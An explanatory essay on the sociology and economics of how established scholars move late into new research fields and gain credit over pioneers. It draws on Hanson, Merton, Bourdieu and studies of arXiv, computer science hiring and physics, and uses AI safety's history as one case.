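# How established scholars move into promising new research areas, and what this does to AI safety research

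## What is the claim about established scholars and new fields?

A common view in the sociology, economics and history of science is that outsiders and junior researchers start new fields. Scholars with high standing arrive once a field looks promising, then take much of the credit, money and control over its direction. *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, a blog essay by the economist Robin Hanson, sets out this whole view, but parts of it are older. Thomas Kuhn remarked on the youth of scientific revolutionaries in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and the sociologist Robert Merton was writing about unequal credit in the same decade.

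An established scholar is a researcher with standing in some field, which a post, prizes, citations or grants can show. A pioneer is someone who worked on a topic before many people thought it promising. An entrant is someone who starts work in a field after training or making a name elsewhere. One person can be all three, such as an eminent physicist who takes up a neglected question in biology.

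### What academic science rewards

Scientists share most of their findings freely by publishing them. In return, colleagues give them recognition, which brings jobs and money. Merton described this exchange in 1957 as a reward system. *Making visible the invisible through the analysis of acknowledgements in the humanities* (2017) quotes him as saying that recognition goes to people who have made "genuinely original contributions to the common stock of knowledge". Originality here means being first, so when two people reach the same result, the one who publishes first normally gets most of the credit.

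In the interview study *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), astronomers described pressure to publish quickly as first author, especially early in a career. They valued citations as a sign of influence on their field, and grants for the recognition as well as the money. They valued a post more if it was at a more prestigious institution. They also gave particular credit for major discoveries that had been risky to attempt, so the system does reward risky work if it succeeds.

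Written promotion rules also support this. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti et al., 2025) covers 532 policies for promotion to full professor, from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. When the policies are weighted by the number of researchers in each country, 97% include research output as a criterion, 93% include teaching and 79% include funding. Between 60% and 70% include awards, and 61% count publications.

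Most of these measures depend on an existing audience. Citations come from readers who write papers, and grants come from funders interested in the topic. A researcher whose subject has neither will score badly however good the work is. The rule of priority helps only partly, because it credits whoever first reaches a result, and nobody keeps a comparable record of who first thought a subject worth studying.

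Over a career, these rewards build up status, which is a person's rank in the eyes of others. Status affects how others receive a person's work, apart from the work's quality. Prestige is status that comes from admired achievement or from a tie to an admired institution. In *Intellectual Status Isn't That Different*, Hanson counts wealth, charisma and beauty as other markers of status, which work for intellectuals much as they do for everyone else. Well-known scientists also often get more reward than lesser-known ones for the same contribution, which Merton called the "Matthew effect" (*Tracing scientific influence*, 2010). Researchers writing for Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, had found that prestigious universities dominate academic hiring. They expected ideas from those universities to be overrepresented in a field, because newly hired academics bring ideas with them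 from the place that trained them.

### The claim as a sequence

Hanson's essay begins with two people, a cautious one who chooses a standard view and another who chooses a contrarian one. Over the next decade or more, the cautious person builds up better publications, contacts and positions while the contrarian works on an idea with little support. The idea then becomes respectable, and the cautious person considers working on it too.

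People who hand out jobs and money and want to back a new trend early must now choose between the contrarian and the cautious person. The contrarian worked on the area first and knows it better. The cautious person knows the standard methods, can explain the area to a standard audience, and brings it more prestige. If the cautious person wins the first few contests, students, reporters and journals follow, and the lead keeps growing. The methods and topics this person favours come to look like the important ones, which makes it easier to present the latecomer as the real innovator.

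None of this requires anyone to steal ideas or act in bad faith, though Hanson sardonically advises those who want credit to wait, pick a ripe idea, rename it and disparage the people who had it first. He says he has known people to whom similar things happened, and he names eight cases, including himself. They range from Alfred Russel Wallace, who hit on natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, to Eric Drexler, an early promoter of nanotechnology. Hanson is listing cases he remembers, mostly of famous people, and he doesn't count the pioneers who kept their lead, so the list cannot show how often the full sequence occurs.

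### Four claims in one

The sequence bundles together several statements that can be true or false separately. Four of them matter most.

- The timing claim: established scholars enter a new field late, after outsiders or juniors have opened it and it has begun to look promising.
- The quality claim: the work that established newcomers do there is worth less than their standing would lead people to expect.
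- The credit claim: pioneers lose recognition, and the posts and money that go with it, to established newcomers.
- The content claim: the field's questions and methods change because established newcomers arrive.

Quantum computing, one of Hanson's examples, shows how these can differ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told its early history in *On Deutsches, Shors, and Vaziranis*, a reply to Hanson. The physicist David Deutsch defined the quantum Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that exploits quantum mechanics, when almost nobody else was thinking about the subject. His one concrete algorithm was weak. It used a single query to determine whether two bits differ, and it succeeded half the time. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani at Berkeley then applied the methods of theoretical computer science and found the first problem of its type on which a quantum computer has a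 more than polynomial advantage over a classical one. Dan Simon tried to prove that the advantage was an illusion, but instead found strong evidence that it was real. A year later Peter Shor, an expert on combinatorics and discrete geometry, adapted Simon's algorithm to factor large numbers, which is enough to break the RSA cryptosystem.

The timing loosely fits Hanson's sequence, since Deutsch came first and more conventional researchers followed. But "conservative", Aaronson's half-joking word for them, refers to their conformity, not their rank, and a conventional researcher can be quite junior. A proper test has to measure people's standing before they enter a field, because a successful field makes its pioneers eminent. It also has to account for established scholars being a minority of all researchers, which would make them a minority of a field's earliest authors even if they moved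 as fast as anyone. A finding that established scholars make up as large a share of the earliest authors as of the later ones would count against the timing claim.

Kuhn supports the claim less than he may seem to. He wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm, a new framework for a whole field, have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field". An eminent chemist who turns to biology is very new to biology, and so would fit Kuhn's remark but, by arriving early, would count against the timing claim. Kuhn also called the point about youth a cliché and said in a footnote that it badly needed systematic investigation.

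Shor's algorithm is evidence against the quality claim, because a newcomer to the topic did what its pioneer had not managed to do. A trial would also count against the claim if expert readers, not knowing the names, rated eminent newcomers' papers as highly as those newcomers' reputations would predict. Citation counts are weaker evidence, because status raises them. The opposite view, that eminent newcomers improve a field, would be weakened if their papers mostly restated earlier work in a new vocabulary.

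The claim about credit is harder to test. In its simple form, it is false if textbooks, prize committees and funders keep naming and paying the pioneers as the field grows. Aaronson thinks this happened in quantum computing, where Deutsch and Shor are both celebrated and deserve to be. If popular accounts give anyone too little credit, he thinks, it is the people in between, such as Bernstein, Vazirani and Simon. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never said contrarians get no credit. He was asking whether their relative credit matches the value they provide and the risks they take. Testing that different claim requires an agreed measure of what each person deserves. A pioneer's share of the credit can also shrink while the total grows, and a tenth of the credit for a large field may be worth more than all the credit for an obscure one. In the same discussion, the mathematician Greg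 Kuperberg pointed out that Mr. Standard, as he put it, faces far more competition than Mr. Contrarian, and that many people who do respectable, conventional work never get tenure, or a job at all. Comparing neglected pioneers with only the successful latecomers leaves these people out.

The content claim depends heavily on timing. If a field's topics, methods and cited literature had begun to shift before anyone eminent arrived, something else started the shift, perhaps a new result or new funding. If junior people who entered at the same time changed the field just as much, the cause was the influx of people, not the eminence of some of them. Quantum computing did move from the foundations of physics towards the theory of algorithms. Few people in the field would call that a loss, and the content claim does not cover whether a change is for the better.

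### Two claims that people confuse with it

The claim about established newcomers differs from the physicist Max Planck's view that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Some research supports Planck. *The Impact of Heterogeneous Shared Leadership in Scientific Teams* (2023) reports findings by Cui and colleagues that ageing scientists favour older references and that senior researchers challenge new ideas. But this resistance concerns what scientists believe, usually about their own field, whereas the claim about established newcomers concerns where they choose to work. A senior scholar may think a new topic excellent and still wait until it has funding. Unlike Planck's opponents, who never accept the new idea, Hanson's latecomer eventually does and takes over.

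One well-known result is closely related to both. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to research fields after eminent life scientists died prematurely. The dead scientists' collaborators published fewer papers in those fields, while other researchers published markedly more, and these outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* uses evidence of this kind to argue that senior insiders keep outsiders out. This evidence concerns how eminent scientists affect a field they already lead, and doesn't show whether they entered it early or late.

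The other related idea is that whole disciplines move into each other's subjects, as when economists began studying crime and the family, or physicists began studying biology. These entrants' advantage comes from a method and shared training, so even a graduate student with no reputation can take part. The field they enter is often an old one with its own professors. In practice, this process overlaps with the movement of established scholars, because an eminent entrant usually brings a discipline's methods as well as a reputation. One way to separate the effects of reputation and method is to compare eminent and obscure entrants from the same discipline.

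### AI safety as a case

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Alignment, one part of it, tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Many of the field's founders worried most about existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The field is a useful case because most of the sequence seems to have happened within about 25 years. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit outside the universities, in 2000. Until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Early exceptions included the Oxford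 philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre on the problem in 2016. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, took it up publicly later. Hanson had argued about AI risk from the start, as a relative sceptic. His *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022) observed that the conversation had grown much larger and that its members had not engaged him for years, though his scepticism may explain that just as well as his early arrival does. *Diary of a Doomer*, a first-hand account by an AI professor, credits the field's acceptance mainly to the practical usefulness of alignment methods for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Hanson's story leaves out this kind of commercial value, which could have drawn in eminent people and changed the field's questions at the same time.

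## Why would high-status latecomers come out ahead?

Hanson's sequence will happen regularly only if people who hand out credit, jobs and money favour an eminent newcomer over a pioneer who knows the subject better, and if eminent scholars have a reason to arrive late. Sociologists have written mostly about why people favour the eminent. Economics is more useful for explaining the delay.

### How reputation attracts credit and readers

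The best-known explanation is the Matthew effect, the extra credit that goes to scientists who are already famous. Merton named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more and those who have little lose even that. He drew on interviews with American Nobel laureates that Harriet Zuckerman, then a doctoral student at Columbia, had conducted in the early 1960s. He gave the laureates' testimony extra weight because they were describing a bias that had helped them. His own paper was arguably an example of the effect. Merton, a Columbia professor, was its only author. He acknowledged in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been his co-author.

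Merton found the effect in two situations. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers remember the name they already recognise, and a later employer may wonder how much of the work the junior author did. When two scientists make the same discovery independently, colleagues usually credit the better-known one. One laureate in physics was irritated early in his career to see a famous man get credit for something he himself had also worked out, and by the time of the interview he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Junior authors who go on to do good independent work, however, tend to get credit for their earlier joint papers too.

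Neither of these situations fits a pioneer and an eminent latecomer, because they don't write together and one of them came first. The Matthew effect applies to them only if the people judging them can't easily tell who did what, or when. Deans and funders outside a new field may plausibly have this difficulty, but the few people already working in it are much less likely to.

Reputation also affects what scientists read. Surveys that Merton cited found that a chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and that between 15% and 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read depended on who the author was. Jonathan and Stephen Cole asked more than 1,300 American physicists which of 120 colleagues' work they were familiar with. On average, 85% knew a Nobel laureate's work, and 17% knew the work of a physicist with no awards. Merton thought this habit could confirm itself,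 because readers who expect a famous scientist's paper to be important read it with special care and so get more out of it. He also retold a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name had gone missing from a paper sent to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Reviewers took the author for a crank and rejected the paper, but changed their minds once they learned who had written it.

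Merton thought some of this was good for science, because researchers hear about a discovery sooner when a well-known person announces it. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put it on, the student would get too little credit. An eminent newcomer to an obscure field could likewise bring readers to its pioneers' results while taking part of the credit for them.

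The Matthew effect is about credit for work already done, while cumulative advantage, a related idea of Merton's, is about what people can do next. Recognition brings a scientist better equipment, abler assistants and more time for research. These lead to more good work and more recognition, which widens the gap between this scientist and others of similar ability. A latecomer who wins a field's first large grant may therefore be doing better work than the pioneer some years later, even if the pioneer was better at the start. To anyone who compares the two at that point, it will look as if the funder chose well.

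Evidence for this is mixed. Merton reported that Paul Allison and John Stewart studied about 2,000 American scientists and found more inequality in both publications and citations among those further into their careers. A later study, which Allison also worked on, followed real cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time and found that inequality grew in publications but not in citations. Merton also expected something to limit the process, because otherwise a few universities would end up with all the laureates. He speculated that talented young scientists might not want to stay in the shadow of famous masters. A subject the masters have ignored would suit these young scientists, which gives juniors a reason to enter it first even if seniors have no reason to wait.

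In his 1968 paper on the Matthew effect, Merton wrote that he knew of no study checking whether, when two scientists independently make the same discovery, the more eminent one is cited sooner and more widely. Stephen Cole later found that when physicists' papers were of roughly equal quality, those by authors with better reputations were cited sooner. But he measured quality by later citations, which reputation can also raise. Experiments that vary an author's fame avoid this problem.

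### Taking a reputation into another field

Most of these examples concern people who were famous in the field where they were working. Fame may help less in a new field, as one case in Merton's later essay suggests. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two joint papers back to back in the same journal, each as lead author of one. Other authors cited Hubby's about 310 times and Lewontin's about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, because the papers were for population geneticists, who knew Lewontin well, while Hubby was known mainly among biochemical geneticists. Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, which may also explain part of the gap. If Lewontin and Hubby were right, Hubby's reputation helped him little even in a neighbouring speciality.

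The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a more general account of what scientists can take with them into a new area. His *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (1975) described science as a competition for scientific authority, by which he meant technical ability and social power together. He thought nobody could fully separate the two, since anyone judging a researcher's ability also knows something about that researcher's position. A 1976 version, translated into Spanish as *El campo científico*, treated authority as a form of capital that scientists can accumulate and, under certain conditions, convert into other kinds. For example, a physicist with a degree from a prestigious university gets a better first job, then finds it easier to win grants and attract good students, and eventually to join national academies and win prizes.

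Choosing a research topic is then a kind of investment. According to Bourdieu, researchers anticipate, consciously or not, how much recognition a topic is likely to bring someone with their capital. Many go to the problems that respected colleagues already consider important, because a result there brings the most recognition. Crowding lowers the average return, and some researchers leave for less prestigious topics with fewer rivals. In a footnote, Bourdieu applied this to whole fields. A scientist with a given amount of capital can expect a higher return in a lower-ranking field, because the competition there is weaker.

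This explains why an eminent scholar would move at all, but it doesn't explain well why they would move late. Competition is weakest before a field becomes fashionable, so a famous scholar who wants to stand out should arrive before the others. Bourdieu also thought that scientists with more capital have higher ambitions, which should make them more willing to take risks. His theory needs another assumption to explain lateness, perhaps that a very young field has no posts, prizes or journals for anyone to win.

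His theory better explains what happens after the move. He argued that the dominant scientists in a field are those who get others to accept a definition of good science that fits what they have and do. His example was the heads of large research bureaucracies, who make big surveys and statistical analysis the standard for everyone. He saw many disputes over priority in the same way. One person notices a phenomenon, often as an anomaly, and another fits it into a theory. Who counts as the discoverer depends partly on whether colleagues rank observation or theory higher. A latecomer with strong formal methods can therefore gain credit even if everyone is honest about the dates.

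*Bourdieu's Rationalist Science of Science* (2011) criticizes Bourdieu for deriving this framework mostly from a priori reasoning about scientists competing for capital. The framework's weakness shows in his disagreement with Merton about Nobel laureates, who often let their co-authors be listed first, and do so more after winning the prize. Merton saw this as an attempt to share credit, though he doubted that it worked. Bourdieu thought laureates could do it without being generous, because readers notice a famous name wherever it appears. The order of names fits both explanations equally well.

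Hanson's distinction between experts and elites suggests that elite status can survive a change of field. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defined experts as people who know about, or are good at, particular things, and whom other experts recognise as such. Elites are generally impressive people whom both the public and other elites accept as suited to leadership. Connections, polish and the ordinary markers of status help them gain that acceptance. Most people are a mixture of the two. An eminent physicist who takes up biology is not an expert there, at least at first, but is still one of the elite.

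In an earlier discussion of the same distinction on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that people are often willing to treat elites as experts. He mentioned Nobel laureates who start writing opinion pieces, and conference audiences who enjoy hearing panellists speculate on subjects they know little about. He also thinks prestige matters more than academics admit in choosing journal editors, department heads and managers of funding programmes. If so, the people who judge between a pioneer and an eminent newcomer may have got their own positions partly through prestige.

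Hanson's evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. In one comparison, his formal preprint on alien civilisations drew fewer than ten comments on his blog and Twitter, whereas Aaronson's discussion of the subject drew 205. A formal preprint is hard to read, though, and a commenter on Hanson's post thought accessibility was part of why people prefer to listen to elites.

### Why a young field may want eminent people

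Newcomers can be rivals, but people in a young field may still want someone eminent to join them, because they need money, posts and students that they can't get by themselves. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) compares new schools of thought to social movements. It defines a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised collective effort to change what scholars study or how they study it, against what most of the field expects. Such a movement is political even when its members care only about ideas, because its success would change who gets posts, attention and money.

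*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes the theory's four main propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints about the central intellectual tendencies of their day. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as research funding, jobs, rare equipment and prestige. It also does better if its members have places to meet potential recruits regularly, and if they present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already in the field. Eminent members can help with all of this, because they often control money and posts, they teach the best students, and they know how to talk to their colleagues.

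Frickel told Muehlhauser that science needs new ideas, but that which ones succeed depends largely on whether their supporters build alliances and organise, rather than on which ideas are best. The pioneers may therefore gain from recruiting an eminent scholar, even one who takes a large part of the credit.

The proposition about high-status complainers, however, places eminent people at the beginning of a movement, where the timing claim predicts outsiders and juniors. Both could be true of the same field. A few obscure people might work on a subject for ten years before anyone eminent takes an interest, and a sociologist might date the movement from when that interest turned the work into an organised effort. Anyone testing the timing claim therefore has to decide what counts as the start of a field before looking at who was there. The propositions are also tentative. Frickel and Gross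 based them on case studies, and by 2014, according to Frickel, other scholars had mostly extended the theory instead of challenging it. He wanted more studies comparing movements across disciplines and countries.

In *Intellectual Status Isn't That Different*, Hanson argues that most people who pay for intellectual work care more about associating with high-status intellectuals than about progress. If he is right, funders may prefer an eminent latecomer to a pioneer who has a good idea but little status.

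In the same essay, Hanson explains how an unequal division of credit might last. When respected people in a field tell its history, they credit each argument or discovery to someone, usually a person of high status. Hanson says that careful historians tend to credit different people, and can usually find someone of lower status who had said much the same thing earlier. He thinks insiders are usually right about how opinion changed over the long run but often wrong about who changed it. He gives no specific examples.

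One reader replied that an insight may become widely known only once a high-status person repeats it. If so, the standard histories would be wrong about who had the idea first but right about who got others to accept it. This is close to Merton's view that work contributes to science only if other scientists notice and use it. The reply also makes the credit claim harder to judge, because spreading an idea is a contribution even though the priority rule doesn't reward it.

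### The costs of moving and the value of waiting

If reputation brings readers, funding and a place in the histories, an eminent scholar could also use it by entering early, so these advantages don't explain why one would wait. The most likely reasons are what the scholar has to give up and how little anyone knows about a field's prospects at the start.

A senior scientist usually has a laboratory, students, colleagues and grants built around one line of work, and would get less out of all of them after moving to another. A doctoral student has much less to lose. Anyone who moves also has to learn a new subject, which has probably become harder over time. Gans and Murray (2013), in *Credit History*, describe the economist Ben Jones's argument that scientists must master an ever larger stock of knowledge before they can contribute anything new, so they train for longer, specialise more narrowly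 and depend more on collaborators. A senior scholar can avoid some of this learning by working with someone who already knows the new subject.

Senior scholars also differ in how much they give up by leaving their field. The laureates Zuckerman interviewed moved confidently into new fields once they believed they had got most of what they could out of the old one. They also preferred to do routine work while they waited for an important problem rather than commit themselves to a minor one. So an eminent scholar with little left to discover in their old field should arrive earlier than one who is still making discoveries.

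Most new subjects come to nothing, and scholars who wait can learn which ones before putting effort into them. But the best problems may be gone by then. Gans and Murray note that rewarding whoever is first speeds up discovery because it penalizes delay. A strong reputation reduces that penalty, since a well-known latecomer can still get a good post and a large audience.

Tenure makes it less risky to enter a new field, but it protects only the job. A tenured professor keeps the salary even if five years in the field produce nothing, while a junior on a temporary contract may lose their career. Judging juniors by their number of publications adds to their risk. Gans and Murray cite a 1981 article in *Science* on how young scientists of the time typically had 50 to 100 publications when they came up for promotion, whereas James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had had 18. This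 suggests that tenured scientists should be the ones taking risks. But tenure does not guarantee grants, students or standing among colleagues, which are most of what a successful senior scientist would be risking.

An invented example shows how these forces can combine. Suppose that a new field has a one-in-ten chance of success, and that success would make it worth 100 units of credit, money and posts. If the field succeeds, anyone who entered early gets 50 units. A junior who enters late gets 10, and a senior who enters late gets 30, because reputation triples the senior's share. A senior loses 8 units by moving into the field, and a junior loses 3. Early entrants lose these units whatever happens, while latecomers lose them only if the field succeeds, because otherwise they stay away. The average gains are as follows.

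| | Enters early | Waits to see whether the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 0.1 × 50 − 8 = −3 | 0.1 × (30 − 8) = 2.2 |
| Junior | 0.1 × 50 − 3 = 2 | 0.1 × (10 − 3) = 0.7 |

The junior does better by going early and the senior by waiting, so juniors open the field and seniors follow. The senior averages slightly more, 2.2 against the junior's 2, and never makes a loss, while the junior loses 3 nine times out of ten. But when the field succeeds, the junior pioneer gets 47 and the senior latecomer 22, so someone looking only at successful fields would conclude that pioneers do very well.

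With a grant of 6 for early entry, the senior would go early, because doing so is now worth −3 + 6 = 3, more than the 2.2 from waiting. Any grant above 5.2 would be enough. A better chance of success would have the same effect. With these payoffs, the senior goes early without a grant once the chance exceeds about 29%, and the junior once it exceeds about 7%. Juniors should therefore enter first and seniors later when a field looks unlikely to succeed. If it looks promising from the start, both should enter early.

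The example assumes that the senior's reputation takes nothing from the pioneer. Suppose instead that the senior's extra 20 units from reputation come out of the pioneer's 50. The pioneer then gets 30 if the field succeeds, and going early is worth 0.1 × 30 − 3 = 0 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7, so the junior waits too, and nobody opens the field. Losing credit is unfair to pioneers, and if they expect to lose enough of it, it can also keep a field from being opened.

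Job insecurity can also make juniors wait. If a junior whose field fails also loses a post worth 2, the expected payoff of early entry falls from 2 to 0.2, and waiting is again the better choice. Whether juniors go first depends on how badly employers treat those whose gamble fails, which varies between countries and disciplines.

### An explanation without status-seeking

The senior in this example might be chasing prestige or just being careful, and the numbers are consistent with both. Without the reputation bonus, a senior latecomer gets 10 like everyone else. Waiting is then worth only 0.2, but that is still much better than the −3 from entering early. If the senior keeps the bonus but gives up only 3 by moving, as the junior does, early entry is worth 2 and waiting is worth 2.7, so the senior still waits. Having more to give up is enough to explain the delay, and so is having a reputation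 that makes up for arriving late. The late arrival of eminent people is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they are exploiting their status.

Waiting for evidence can also be good for science. If every leading researcher dropped productive work for each new idea, most of that effort would be wasted. It might be close to ideal for people with little to lose to explore new ideas and for people with large laboratories to follow up whatever works, as long as the explorers get enough out of it to keep exploring.

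Preferring people with a record can be rational too. Nobody can read everything, and a scientist who has done important work before is more likely than a stranger to do it again. Merton's reasons for expecting this of laureates included that many had learned in excellent laboratories which problems were important, and that they often threw away papers other people would have published. A funder with one grant to give and no time to learn a new subject could reasonably pick the proven person. But good work by unknown people gets missed. For example, the French Academy took 13 years to publish Joseph Fourier's classic paper on heat. Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees judge a paper by its author's name instead of the work. Copying other people's judgement can also lead more people to copy it, as models of academic bubbles show.

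The two explanations differ in some of their predictions, first about what draws eminent people into a field. If they are waiting for evidence, they should come after a result that makes the field more promising, such as Shor's algorithm in quantum computing, whether or not the field has become respectable. If they want status, they should come when money, posts and other eminent people arrive, even if nobody has found anything new. Data on who enters when can help to tell the two explanations apart, though money and good results often arrive together.

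Comparing prizewinners with equally able people who missed out would help separate the effect of status from that of ability. Merton called such people occupants of the "41st chair", because the French Academy has only 40 seats and in every generation has left out some writers as good as its members. He pointed out that the Nobel Prize has left out many such people too. If a laureate and an equally accomplished scientist who narrowly missed the prize both enter the same new field, judges who know both records and care about ability should treat them much alike. If the laureate still gets far more money and attention, status is a better explanation than ability. The comparison works only with well-informed judges, because to anyone else the prize is itself evidence of ability.

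A mathematician's record is good evidence that they can work on a mathematical problem in biology, but weak evidence that they can run a field study. Rational funders would make that distinction, and they would ignore charm, wealth and famous friends. They would also rely less on reputation over time, because after five years the pioneer and the newcomer both have a record in the new field, and what the newcomer did elsewhere should hardly matter. If Hanson is right, the newcomer's advantage should last, or even grow.

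Finally, the explanations predict different treatment of the pioneers. Scholars who waited for evidence have no reason to hide where it came from, and would normally cite the pioneers who produced it. Only someone who wants the credit has a reason to rename the pioneers' ideas and leave out their papers. But a latecomer may also leave out the papers because they don't know about them, especially if the pioneers published in places that people in the latecomer's old field never read. To tell these apart, one would have to check whether the omissions continue after someone points them out.

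## Who enters a new field first, and when do senior scholars arrive?

Nobody seems to have tested the timing claim directly by comparing the standing of early and late entrants across many new fields. Some researchers have used age or career length as a substitute for standing. Others have followed people who already had careers to see which of them moved when their field changed.

### Authors at the start of a field

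The study that comes closest is *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021). It uses arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before journal publication. Authors label each paper with one or more subjects, which the study treats as fields. It tracks each field's share of the site's papers year by year up to 2018. In 66 of the 72 fields analysed, the pattern fitted the Gumbel distribution well, a curve that rises quickly and falls slowly. The curve depends only on when the field peaked and how spread out in time it was. Subtracting the peak date from a paper's date and dividing by the spread therefore puts fast and slow fields on a common timescale.

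Singh and colleagues then divided this common curve into stages. The creation stage covers the first 2.5% of the area under the curve, adoption runs from there to 16%, the peak stage to 50%, early decay to 84%, and late decay to the end. For each stage they calculated how far authors were through their careers as (n − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of papers an author has on arXiv and n is the paper's position among them in date order. The third of 21 papers, for example, scores 10%. The average was 8% in the creation stage and 60% in late decay. Authors in the creation stage also posted in more fields over their careers, 16.9 against 7.9, and wrote in teams of about two instead of four or five.

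Much of the gap between 8% and 60% may come from the way the study measures careers, which makes it weaker support for the timing claim than it looks. arXiv opened in 1991, and most of the labels date from its early years, when nearly everyone was posting their first papers there. A professor with thirty years of journal articles who posted a first paper in 1992 would score 0%, the same as a doctoral student. The study also covers only authors with an identifier from ORCID, a registry that opened in 2012. Authors from the early 1990s are in the sample only if they were still active some twenty years later, and by then most of them had written many more papers, which lowers the score of their early papers. Creation-stage authors had 55 papers each on average, against 27 for those in late decay, which also helps to explain why the creation-stage authors worked in more fields. Singh and colleagues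 compared their results with those from shuffling papers among a field's stages, but this corrects for neither problem.

Another of their results depends less on career length. Papers from the creation stage had 2.36 labels on average, compared with 2.05 for papers from late decay, so the early work combined more subjects. This fits Kuhn's remark about newcomers, whatever their age or rank.

### How new topics reach university departments

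Hiring records show more about who brings a topic into a department. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates. They searched the titles of about 200,000 papers for vocabulary from five topics. They counted a topic as arriving through hiring if the first person to work on it in a department was a new recruit who had published on it before arriving or within two years afterward, to allow for slow publication. Otherwise, they counted it as taken up by someone already in the department.

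Researchers found 241 cases of a topic reaching a department, and 88 (37%) came about through hiring. To see whether this was more than chance, they shuffled paper titles among authors and counted again.

| Topic | Share that came through hiring | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design (rules for self-interested participants) | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation (updating results without starting again) | 39% | 20% |
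| Topic modelling (finding themes in large sets of texts) | 35% | 23% |
| Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) | 35% | 34% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |

Most new faculty come from doctoral or postdoctoral work, so hiring mainly measures the arrival of juniors. Hiring mattered for four of the topics. Deep learning is the exception, perhaps because, as Morgan and colleagues suggest, it became so popular that many existing faculty took it up. That would fit established people rushing into a field that already looked good. But "existing faculty" includes assistant professors who arrived three years earlier as well as heads of department, so the remaining 63% of cases cannot show how many eminent people moved, or when.

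The study's results on prestige come mostly from a simulation. In 81% of the hiring cases, a topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. But only 12% of computer science faculty work at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them, so almost anything that travels with new faculty will move in that direction. In the simulation, an idea starts in one department and has a fixed probability of passing along each hiring link. A higher probability represents a better idea. Good ideas spread widely from almost any department, while weak ones spread much further if they start at a prestigious one. The formula that Morgan and colleagues fitted to the results implies that an idea from a department in the fifth decile of prestige must be about 6.6 times as likely to pass along each link as one from the top decile to reach as many departments.

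The "outsiders and juniors" in the timing claim may be quite different people. Half of the computer science faculty in these data got their doctorates from 18 departments. A new assistant professor who brings quantum computing to a department that has none is junior, but may well have trained at one of those 18 and so not be an outsider.

### Who moves when a field changes

Another approach is to follow established scholars as opportunities shift. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) does this for 2,094 high-energy physicists, mostly theorists. Particle accelerators had long driven their field, but the largest, the Large Hadron Collider, found nothing that existing theory hadn't predicted, while astronomical observations were raising new questions. Gautheron used the vocabulary of abstracts to estimate how each physicist divided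 their attention among research areas in 2000–2009 and again in 2015–2019, then measured the fraction of attention that moved. Someone who went from 60% neutrinos and 40% dark matter to the reverse would score 0.2. Partial moves were normal and complete ones rare, with half of the physicists scoring between 0.21 and 0.40.

Gautheron borrowed Bourdieu's idea of capital to explain who moved more. Physicists with expertise in many areas moved most, and those whose collaborators had varied expertise also moved slightly more. Older physicists, those with large networks of collaborators and those who published a lot moved less. Staying at one institution made no clear difference once Gautheron allowed for age, though the data on affiliations were poor. Together, these factors explained only 17% of the variation between individuals.

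How much physicists would have to learn also affected where they went. Gautheron estimated how hard it was to move between each pair of areas, and found a correlation of 0.76 between this difficulty and the proportion of physicists in one area who lacked expertise in the other. For example, research on dark matter doubled largely because people came to it from neighbouring parts of particle physics. Their expertise would have been of little use in research on modified gravity, a rival explanation of the same astronomical anomalies.

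The best-connected and most productive physicists moved into new areas less, which is consistent with people staying where they are when they have more to lose. Bourdieu's theory predicts that these physicists would take more risks. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023), which studied physics, chemistry and biomedicine, also found that many scientists with past successes were less likely to switch topics later.

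The rise of deep learning was a much faster change. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did far better than earlier systems at recognising images, and within a few years neural networks had displaced much of the statistical work machine learning researchers had been doing. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 people who had published at either of the two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before. They used software to measure how similar each person's new papers were to their earlier ones, and concluded that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly.

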